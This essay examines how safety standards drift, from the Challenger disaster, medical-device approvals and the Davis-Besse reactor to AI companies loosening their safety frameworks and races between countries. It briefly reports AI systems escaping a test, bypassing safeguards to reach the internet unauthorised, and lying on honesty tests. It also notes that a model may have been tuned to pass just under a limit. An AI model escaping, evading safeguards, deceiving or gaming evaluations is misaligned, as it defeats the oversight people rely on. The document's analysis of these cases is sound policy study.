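Later work by the same researchers found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. One that draws attention to how close the harm came, such as a tree falling just beside a house, can make people more careful. In 1988 debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis, and the crew may have survived only because the exposed spot had a thick aluminium plate behind it. The debris had come from the booster's nose, and once NASA had changed the material there, it treated the matter as closed and stopped considering the general danger of debris strikes.

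These were hypothetical choices by individuals, whereas an agency decides through committees with written records. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that committees at NASA offered little protection. Reviewers at each level depended on analysis from the level below, so NASA's four tiers of review ratified the original judgement. Its outside safety panel was independent but visited infrequently and seldom heard about problems that NASA's engineers had not already called serious.

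### Approval by comparison with an earlier product

In some fields, the law makes earlier approvals the baseline for new ones. Under a 1976 American law, a company can sell many medical devices after showing the FDA that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The older device may have reached the market the same way. In 1996 the Supreme Court observed that the process focused on equivalence, not safety.

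If the examiner can't detect, or doesn't object to, a 3% drop in performance from one device to the next, a device may retain only 0.97ⁿ of the original's performance after n steps. The fifth successor can then be 14% worse than the original, the tenth 26% and the fifteenth 37%, even though the examiner judged each device equivalent to its predecessor. Comparing each device with the original would have kept the gap within 3%.

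Real chains can be much longer. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ancestry of a metal hip implant made by DePuy through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the early metal hips among them had gone out of use because of poor results. The FDA had cleared DePuy's implant without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010, when about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

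Kushal Kadakia and colleagues reported in 2023 that medical devices were about six times as likely to have the most serious kind of recall if the device they were compared with for approval had had one. Part of the difference may be due to the type of device, since a heart pump is riskier than a thermometer regardless of what it was compared with. Most new devices are small variations on old ones and many are better, so approving them by equivalence makes improvements available sooner than requiring a full trial for each. But in 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, concluded that the process could not establish that a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing the process.

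Aircraft makers also use precedent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that Boeing could get the 737 MAX approved as a variant of the 737, which spared airlines costly simulator training for their pilots. The first 737 had entered service half a century earlier.

An AI licensing body would be tempted to work in the same way, because developers release new models every few months and each resembles the last. If it licensed any model that was at most 10% riskier than the one before, and a developer released four a year, the accepted risk after three years could be 1.1¹², or about three times the original, without any large increase for anyone to challenge. Comparing every model with a fixed limit on risk would prevent this, provided the body could measure the risk well enough.

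### A regulator that absorbed the warnings

NASA both operated the shuttle and judged its safety, so the shuttle's history can't show whether a separate regulator would have stopped the drift. The Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio had a separate regulator, but it didn't stop the drift there. In March 2002, workers found a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, where boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, never meant to bear the load, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

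For years, crusts of boric acid had built up on the reactor's lid, and rust particles had clogged air filters in the building far more often than normal. Boric acid deposits were familiar at reactors of this type, and neither the owner, FirstEnergy, nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors who knew about them treated them as urgent. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at a plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect the lids by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling in the spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut FirstEnergy's plant down but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

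The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although its own standard required reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. He found that the cost of an early shutdown had heavily influenced the decision. The NRC's chairman disputed this. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about its earlier inspections and paid $28 million in 2006 to settle the criminal case, so the failure was partly due to the NRC not having accurate information. But the NRC already had enough evidence to draft the shutdown order. Like NASA, it had let the burden of proof shift without changing its written standard.

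### The problem of hindsight

After an accident, warnings look clearer than they did at the time. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended judged that outcome more probable than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Historians of disasters have the same problem, because they know which of thousands of anomalies turned out to matter.

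Revising an expectation after a surprise is often just learning. The shuttle came back from every flight with something wrong, and NASA would never have flown it if it had stopped for each anomaly. But NASA did stop for some problems. For example, it halted flights to repair cracked fuel ducts because it recognised them as a threat to the vehicle.

A fairer test judges an organisation only by what it wrote down beforehand. Thiokol predicted that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, but the nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, and flights continued before anyone had redesigned the joint. The prediction would have been wrong even if Challenger had not been lost. The warning about cold meets this test less clearly. Vaughan notes that in 1985 engineers thought such a cold spell was unlikely to recur in Florida, although Thiokol's own tests should have made them cautious when one did. The Davis-Besse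 plant had run without an accident, but the hole in its reactor lid still showed that the regulator had misjudged the danger.

### Normalization of deviance in AI development

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI companies are exposed to the same process. Drawing on Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, they identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle, past success gives false assurance, divided organisations keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside overseers gradually lose their independence. They conclude that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

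Three Mile Island fits the theory well. The accident began when a relief valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977 without serious harm, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The 737 MAX fits less well because it had been approved for only 19 months when the first one crashed, so there was no long record of accepted warnings in service. The main failure was that the FAA did not know what Boeing knew. Barkett and colleagues chose all three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, but acknowledge that such cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster.

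For AI, they rely mostly on public evidence, such as safety researchers leaving leading companies in protest and the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026. They concede that this evidence is consistent with normalization but doesn't prove it, since companies learning under difficult conditions might produce the same evidence. They also concede that AI companies think about such risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. But an engineer could measure an eroded O-ring to a thousandth of an inch, and nobody can measure a model's tendency to deceive nearly that precisely.

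Barkett and colleagues' argument about past success is their strongest, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Millions of harmless conversations with a model are good evidence against common harms, but they reveal little about the risk of a rare catastrophe and even less about a more capable successor. If METR is right that Anthropic's models pose little risk mainly because their abilities are limited, the safe record so far is like a series of successful launches in warm weather, which don't show that a launch in the cold would be safe. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers treat earlier deployments as precedent, not proof, and provide separate safety evidence for each more capable generation.

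They also propose a way to test whether the drift is happening. Companies publish successive versions of their safety frameworks, so researchers can date each change. The revisions should follow new findings about risk if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are normalizing deviance.

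## How does competition between companies and countries lower the bar?

A company or government may lower its safety standards because a rival has lowered its own or might do so. This race to the bottom can happen even when no official is corrupt or deceived, and everyone in it may regret the result. The closest thing to a record of such a race in AI is the safety frameworks that developers publish, because in several of them the company now states what it may do if its competitors are less careful.

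### The race as a game

Suppose two countries each decide whether to examine a new technology strictly or leniently. If both are strict, each gets a benefit of 3, from safe products and a fair share of the market. If only one is lenient, its companies launch earlier and take most of the market, so it gets 4 and the strict country gets 0. If both are lenient, neither gains an advantage and both have more accidents, so each gets 1.

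| A country's own choice | Its payoff if the other is strict | Its payoff if the other is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0 |
| Lenient | 4 | 1 |

A country does better with lenient safety standards whether its rival is strict (4 instead of 3) or lenient (1 instead of 0). Both countries therefore choose leniency and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been strict.

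If strict countries shut out products that have not passed a strict examination, a lone lenient country loses its export market and gets only 2. Strictness now yields more against a strict rival (3 instead of 2), so when both countries are strict, neither gains by becoming lenient. But mutual leniency is also stable, because a country that became strict alone would still drop from 1 to 0. The outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. If a country thinks the other will be strict with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from strictness and 2p + (1 − p) from leniency, so strictness is better only when p is above one half.

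Repetition can also keep both countries strict, even without trade barriers. Suppose they play the original game every year, value each year's benefit at 80% of the previous year's, and will both be lenient forever once either is caught cheating. Staying strict is worth 3/0.2 = 15. Cheating that the other country notices after a year is worth 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 8, but cheating that stays hidden for five years is worth slightly more than 15. So slow detection can make an agreement fail even when both countries prefer it to both being lenient.

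### The California effect

In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel called the opposite of a race to the bottom the "California effect". American law lets California set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the country, and since 1977 it has let other states copy them. Carmakers couldn't afford to give up the California market, and building one clean car was often cheaper than building two versions. More than a dozen states adopted the stricter limits.

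A country with a large market can bring another country to strict standards without a treaty, because it loses less by acting alone. Suppose its home market is big enough that being the only strict country is worth 1.5 to it instead of 0. Strictness is then its better choice whether the other country is strict (3 against 2) or lax (1.5 against 1). The other country can see this and becomes strict too, because it prefers 3 to 2.

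Foreign regulators had influence over the Boeing 737 MAX because Boeing could not sell the aircraft globally on the FAA's approval alone. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European Union's regulator followed on 12 March. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March. The European regulator then carried out its own review and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA had.

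Shipowners can register a ship in a country with light rules and low fees, which gives countries a reason to compete by being lenient. Since 1982, a group of mostly European maritime authorities has coordinated inspections of foreign ships in its members' ports. These authorities detain dangerous ships and inspect ships from poorly performing registries more often.

Countries also race to lower their standards less often than the simple game suggests. In 1995 the economist Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed research on American environmental rules and found little evidence that the rules had greatly harmed manufacturers' competitiveness. Compliance usually cost little compared with wages and materials. This finding is less reassuring for AI, because developers replace their models every few months and a six-month delay could use up most of a model's useful life.

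### Certifiers that compete for customers

Competition can lower a standard within one country if applicants choose their examiner. Many American drivers must have their car's exhaust tested at a private garage. Where the state limits the fee, a garage can't compete much on price, but it can attract customers by passing cars more readily.

In 2013 Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel published an analysis of 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The economist Thomas Hubbard had earlier found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

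Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Since the 1970s, borrowers have mostly paid for their own ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch, a smaller agency, gained a larger share of an industry's ratings, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave more generous ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, this is better evidence of competition's effect than a general rise in ratings over time would be.

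The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006, Moody's gave that rating to about 30 securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. These figures show how badly the ratings failed, but not how much competition contributed, because Moody's also had poor models and underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

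A company can get an unsafe product approved by trying several examiners, even if none of them lowers its standards. If each independent examiner has a 5% chance of approving the product, trying five raises the chance of at least one approval to 23%, just as repeating one test five times would. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which government-licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of regulating AI. The evidence from garages and rating agencies suggests that the success of such a scheme would depend heavily on who chooses the body and who can see that another has already refused approval.

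### Anthropic's pledge to pause

So far, AI developers have mostly assessed the safety of their own models. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and limited it to catastrophes, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. This condition concerned Anthropic's own safeguards, not those of other developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels." But from October 2024, the policy included a note that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent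 safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its rivals from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Of the stricter ones Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

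- If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- If every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.

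No promise to delay applies when a close rival is careless, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. In the game with trade barriers, a country follows the same strategy if it is strict only when it expects the other country to be. This strategy can help preserve existing strictness, but it gives a careless rival no reason to change.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Any company has that discretion, and the old policy had been valuable because it took some of it away.

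Barkett and colleagues proposed checking whether changes follow new findings or competitors' moves, and earlier revisions make that check possible.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of three | Frequent testing had crowded out better testing |
| October 2024 | An early level of autonomy no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically | That level did not need them |
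| October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic would then add little to the total risk |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly changed the risk |
| February 2026 | The general promise to pause | One developer's pause might make the world less safe |

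Only the note about rivals and the dropped promise to pause involve competitors. Anthropic justified the other changes with claims about risk or method, some of which are plausible. But it doubled the evaluation interval after completing its latest evaluations three days late, and it narrowed the security standard in the same month the standard first took effect. Both changes relaxed a requirement just as it became inconvenient. Anthropic also tightened the policy at times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it let its oversight trust request outside reviews of its risk reports.

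### Would pausing alone help?

Anthropic mainly argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. It says that if a careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy.

If four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to 5.9%. For the pause to do no good, the risk from each of the other three would have to rise to about 2.7%. That could happen if they took over the paused company's customers and staff and rushed to take the lead, but it might not, and Anthropic offers no estimate. The calculation also covers only one year, so it leaves out any safety research the paused company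 would have contributed later.

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

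Ambiguity is a weak reason to remove the promise to pause. An examiner who can't tell whether a product is dangerous normally withholds approval, and Anthropic reports that it applied stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. A better reason to change a promise is that some safeguards are impossible to meet, but the original promise covered that case too, because it required the company to stop until it could meet them.

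Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." A strict rule can corrupt the measurements it depends on if the people taking them know that one result will halt the company. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His argument is at least as good a reason to have outsiders take the measurements as it is to weaken the rule.

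Outsiders disagreed about how serious the change was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. The case partly fits the definition of erosion used for regulators. Anthropic openly announced the change, published its reasons and admitted that rivalry was one of them, but the people who would bear the additional risk had no part in the decision.

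### Rivals' conditions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Competition at first raised the bar. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

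The practice of making safety commitments conditional on what rivals do has also spread. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

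In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are serious limits, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

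In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. But Meta defined that risk by whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival releases a model that can do the same harm, Meta's model is no longer unique, so Meta's bar can drop without any change to the framework's text. Regulators use a similar method when they approve a medical device by comparing it with one already on sale.

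Anthropic added its note about rivals in October 2024, four months before Google DeepMind's condition and six months before OpenAI's. Anthropic went further in February 2026. A race would produce that sequence, but it could also arise if the companies independently discovered that the safeguards they had promised were expensive.

Companies can fall below a safety standard without changing its text. Gallagher describes findings by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises. In August 2025 xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time. That result, just under the limit, might be luck, or developers might have trained or selected the model to pass.

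OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking in February 2026. It then argued that some safeguards against misalignment were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics thought OpenAI's framework clearly required the safeguards, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before release.

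### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) prominently reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or voided their pledges to pause if their models approached danger levels, and that some cited conditions tied to competitors. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Index's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

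Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B−. Since the previous edition, OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ to C, and Meta's had risen from D to D+. Grades therefore changed little, even for companies that had given up a central promise. An average over 37 indicators can hide a decline in one that matters more than the rest.

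The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios points out that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' grades depend largely on what companies disclose, and four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards. These are good reasons to give little weight to the difference between a C and a C+. They do not affect the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing Anthropic's old and new texts.

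### A threshold met and two delays

The new policy had its first important test in November 2026. It sets a threshold for AI that accelerates research, which Anthropic meets when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in its securities filing of 10 November, based on its forecasts and general pace of progress rather than on its current models. Zinner found no separate announcement. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

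Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards at a similar threshold, and the company had promised not to train or deploy models without them. The new policy sets out plans instead. Anthropic intends to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems. It will also do ambitious security research and report its findings to outside reviewers.

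Anthropic recommends much more demanding standards for the whole industry than it promises to meet alone at the same threshold. It recommends that a developer show that neither the most capable states nor the developer's own insiders, up to the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.

Karnofsky's argument seems stronger after this episode. Part of the reason Anthropic could admit that it had met the threshold is that the admission no longer required it to stop.

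On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later, to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a significantly stronger model to help develop the next one, but Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

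*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Two leading competitors therefore slowed down within three months of each other without a law or a treaty, although slowing down is not the rational choice in the one-round game.

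Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect slowing down to make the company lose. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is a small sacrifice that may prevent an expensive accident. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down weakens their competitive position. In June, Anthropic had argued that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who led the field (Quartz, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's October filing as meaning that it would not pace its development alone. The delay shows that a company can do more than it has promised, but it can also stop doing so without breaking a promise.

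Critics also doubt that companies can have a race to the top without speeding up the ordinary race to build the technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company which stays at the front to set an example induces others to build superintelligence faster as well as more carefully. Amodei concedes that leading the field accelerates it. Whether the added care justifies the added speed depends on whether the best practices are good enough to copy, and Mowshowitz says they are not.

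OpenAI argues that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone," must determine the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But governments also compete with each other.

### Europe postpones its rules

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its main requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were harming Europe's ability to compete. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone the requirements to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

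The EU delayed the requirements partly for the sake of competitiveness, but also because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, which made compliance hard to prove. It made the decision publicly and kept most of the requirements. Still, companies can sell these systems for 16 more months without the checks that legislators thought necessary in 2024, though no new evidence had shown the systems to be safer.

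The delay is weaker evidence about the most capable models, because their developers have had separate obligations under the Act since August 2025 and the agreement left those in place. For these models, Europe has had some of the influence that California had. The American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for such models, although Meta refused. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so safeguards built in for Europe may protect people elsewhere. Safeguards added after training are easier to switch off by country, and a company can decide not to offer a product in Europe. The EU can raise standards elsewhere only as long as companies earn more from its customers than its rules cost them.

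### Rivalry with China

American companies and officials often cite China when they argue against slowing AI development. Amodei wants a slower pace but calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Under this argument, being the only strict country is much worse. If falling behind is worth −8 instead of 0 in the version with trade barriers, strictness is worth 3p − 8(1 − p) and leniency is still worth 2p + (1 − p). Strictness is then the better choice only if p, the chance that the other government is strict, is above 90%. Two governments that both prefer mutual strictness can therefore end up lenient out of fear. This makes persuading a government that second place would be a disaster an effective way to lower its standards, whether or not the claim is true.

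The argument has two weaknesses. First, a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for safety, and it can also slow its rival, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree on both points. Second, the payoffs are based on the assumption that leniency is better than being left behind. If a careless developer could cause a disaster that harms every country, winning the race carelessly may be no better than losing it.

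Many Chinese models are hard for a licensing regime to control because they have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. An American licensing body could forbid companies to host an unapproved model, but it could not stop a person abroad, or a careful one at home, from running a downloaded copy. These models are some months behind the best American ones. If the gap is six months, refusing a licence for a dangerous capability keeps it from the public for about six months. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an epidemic, but a refusal achieves far more for a drug or an aircraft.

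At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined American and European companies in promising to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it set for itself. But that promise is voluntary, and a developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to a column by Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control." Voice of America reported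 that the US Treasury secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in either side's written statements.

An agreement on licensing would require much more. Anthropic argued in June that a credible slowdown needs several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," it wrote, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. In the repeated game, hidden leniency had to last five years before it brought a net gain. With AI, a few months might be enough, because a short lead could decide who builds the next generation of models first. The incident channel could alert each government to accidents in the other country, but it would not reveal that an examiner there had started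 approving models on less evidence.

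## What does a change of political leadership do to a safety standard?

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, 18 months to rewrite its rules. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s to separate safety decisions from the promotion of nuclear power, and gave its five members fixed terms. The new government issued the order because it wanted far more nuclear power and believed that the regulator was an obstacle, not in response to an accident or scientific discovery.

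### What a new government can change

A new government often lacks the votes to change the law behind a licensing regime, but it can change most of the standard without new legislation. It can appoint agency heads who share its aims and dismiss those who don't. It can cut the agency's budget or staff, and set deadlines that limit how long examiners may look for problems. It can also insist on reviewing draft rules before they are published, or transfer part of the work to an agency with other priorities.

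Governments use the same powers to raise safety standards as to lower them. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Obama administration tightened the American rules for controlling offshore wells in 2016, the first Trump administration loosened them in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened some of them again in 2023.

A new president can revoke an executive order immediately, but changing a formal rule takes longer because officials have to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that officials had not justified the decision, partly because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. The administration issued a new version of the rule in 1984.

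### The NRC under Executive Order 14300

In the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), Trump accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the cost. He told it to decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an old one running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order requires caps on those fees to enforce the deadlines. If examiners need more time, the agency has to do the extra work without billing for it.

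The NRC changed its official timetables to match almost at once, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). It's too early to know how the deadlines will affect safety. The FDA's experience is concerning because the drugs it approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems. But a nuclear examiner who runs out of time can still refuse the application, and some of the old delay may not have improved safety.

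On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who had spoken against cuts to the federal workforce. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson called his dismissal illegal. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who wanted to relax some of the NRC's safety standards, also left. She cited family reasons, but people who had spoken with her told Camacho that she left in protest or because she expected to be fired. By January 2026 the commission had a new chairman, Ho Nieh, and a Republican majority of three to two.

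The NRC's staff also shrank. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (Bloomberg Law, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). It had started with fewer than 3,000, so the net loss was at least 15%. With 15% fewer staff and a fifth more applications, the agency would have 29% less staff time for each application (0.85/1.2 = 0.71). Better software or simpler reactor designs could make up for some of this, but Crowell said many of those who left were senior executives and technical experts. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), from Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that the NRC's unmet needs include enough knowledgeable staff for licence reviews.

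### Draft rules and borrowed evidence

In February 2025 Trump extended White House review of new rules to independent agencies. The official purpose was to make these agencies more accountable and consistent. The NRC told Camacho that draft rules now become public only after the White House has agreed to them, and that the president settles any disagreement. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chairman, said this had made the process less transparent. If a safety requirement disappears from a draft before publication, outsiders can't tell whether an engineer or a political appointee removed it. Review can also delay the loosening that the White House wants. A rule to give fusion reactors their own approval route, which the commissioners had been ready to publish in May 2025, was still under White House review in February 2026.

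The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, gained influence as well. Trump's order required the NRC to create a fast route for reactor designs that the Energy Department or the military had already tested, and to examine only the risks those tests had not covered. In September 2025 David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had said the NRC would more or less rubber-stamp such designs. A person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the lawyer had instead proposed that both agencies review designs at the same time.

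The final rule, which the NRC announced in October 2026 after receiving 136 comments, is milder than the order. Applicants may use the other departments' test results, but they must still meet the NRC's own requirements and identify any differences in design or site that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating tests, but its strictness will depend on how carefully a smaller staff working under a deadline checks for differences that an applicant has not mentioned.

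In November the NRC also limited its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to safety-significant issues such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supported the change. But familiar problems can also be dangerous, as boric acid was at Davis-Besse.

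### "As low as reasonably achievable"

The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. American rules limit yearly doses to 5 rem for nuclear workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public. (A rem is a unit of dose adjusted for biological harm. A chest X-ray gives about 0.01 rem.) For some 50 years the NRC has also required its licensees, which include hospitals and universities, to keep doses below these limits and "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA.

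ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. If D is a person's total dose in rem, the added risk of a fatal cancer is kD, where k is roughly 0.0005 per rem. Under this model, no dose is completely safe, so a company that has met the legal limit can still save lives by reducing doses further. The table applies the formula to several long exposures. Its figures slightly overstate the risk to workers, because adults are less sensitive to radiation than children.

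| Exposure | Total dose | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 0.01 rem a year for 70 years | 0.7 rem | 0.04% |
| Public, 0.025 rem a year for 70 years | 1.75 rem | 0.09% |
| Public, at the limit of 0.1 rem a year for 70 years | 7 rem | 0.35% |
| Worker, 0.1 rem a year for 40 years | 4 rem | 0.2% |
| Worker, 2 rem a year for 40 years | 80 rem | 4% |
| Worker, at the limit of 5 rem a year for 40 years | 200 rem | 10% |

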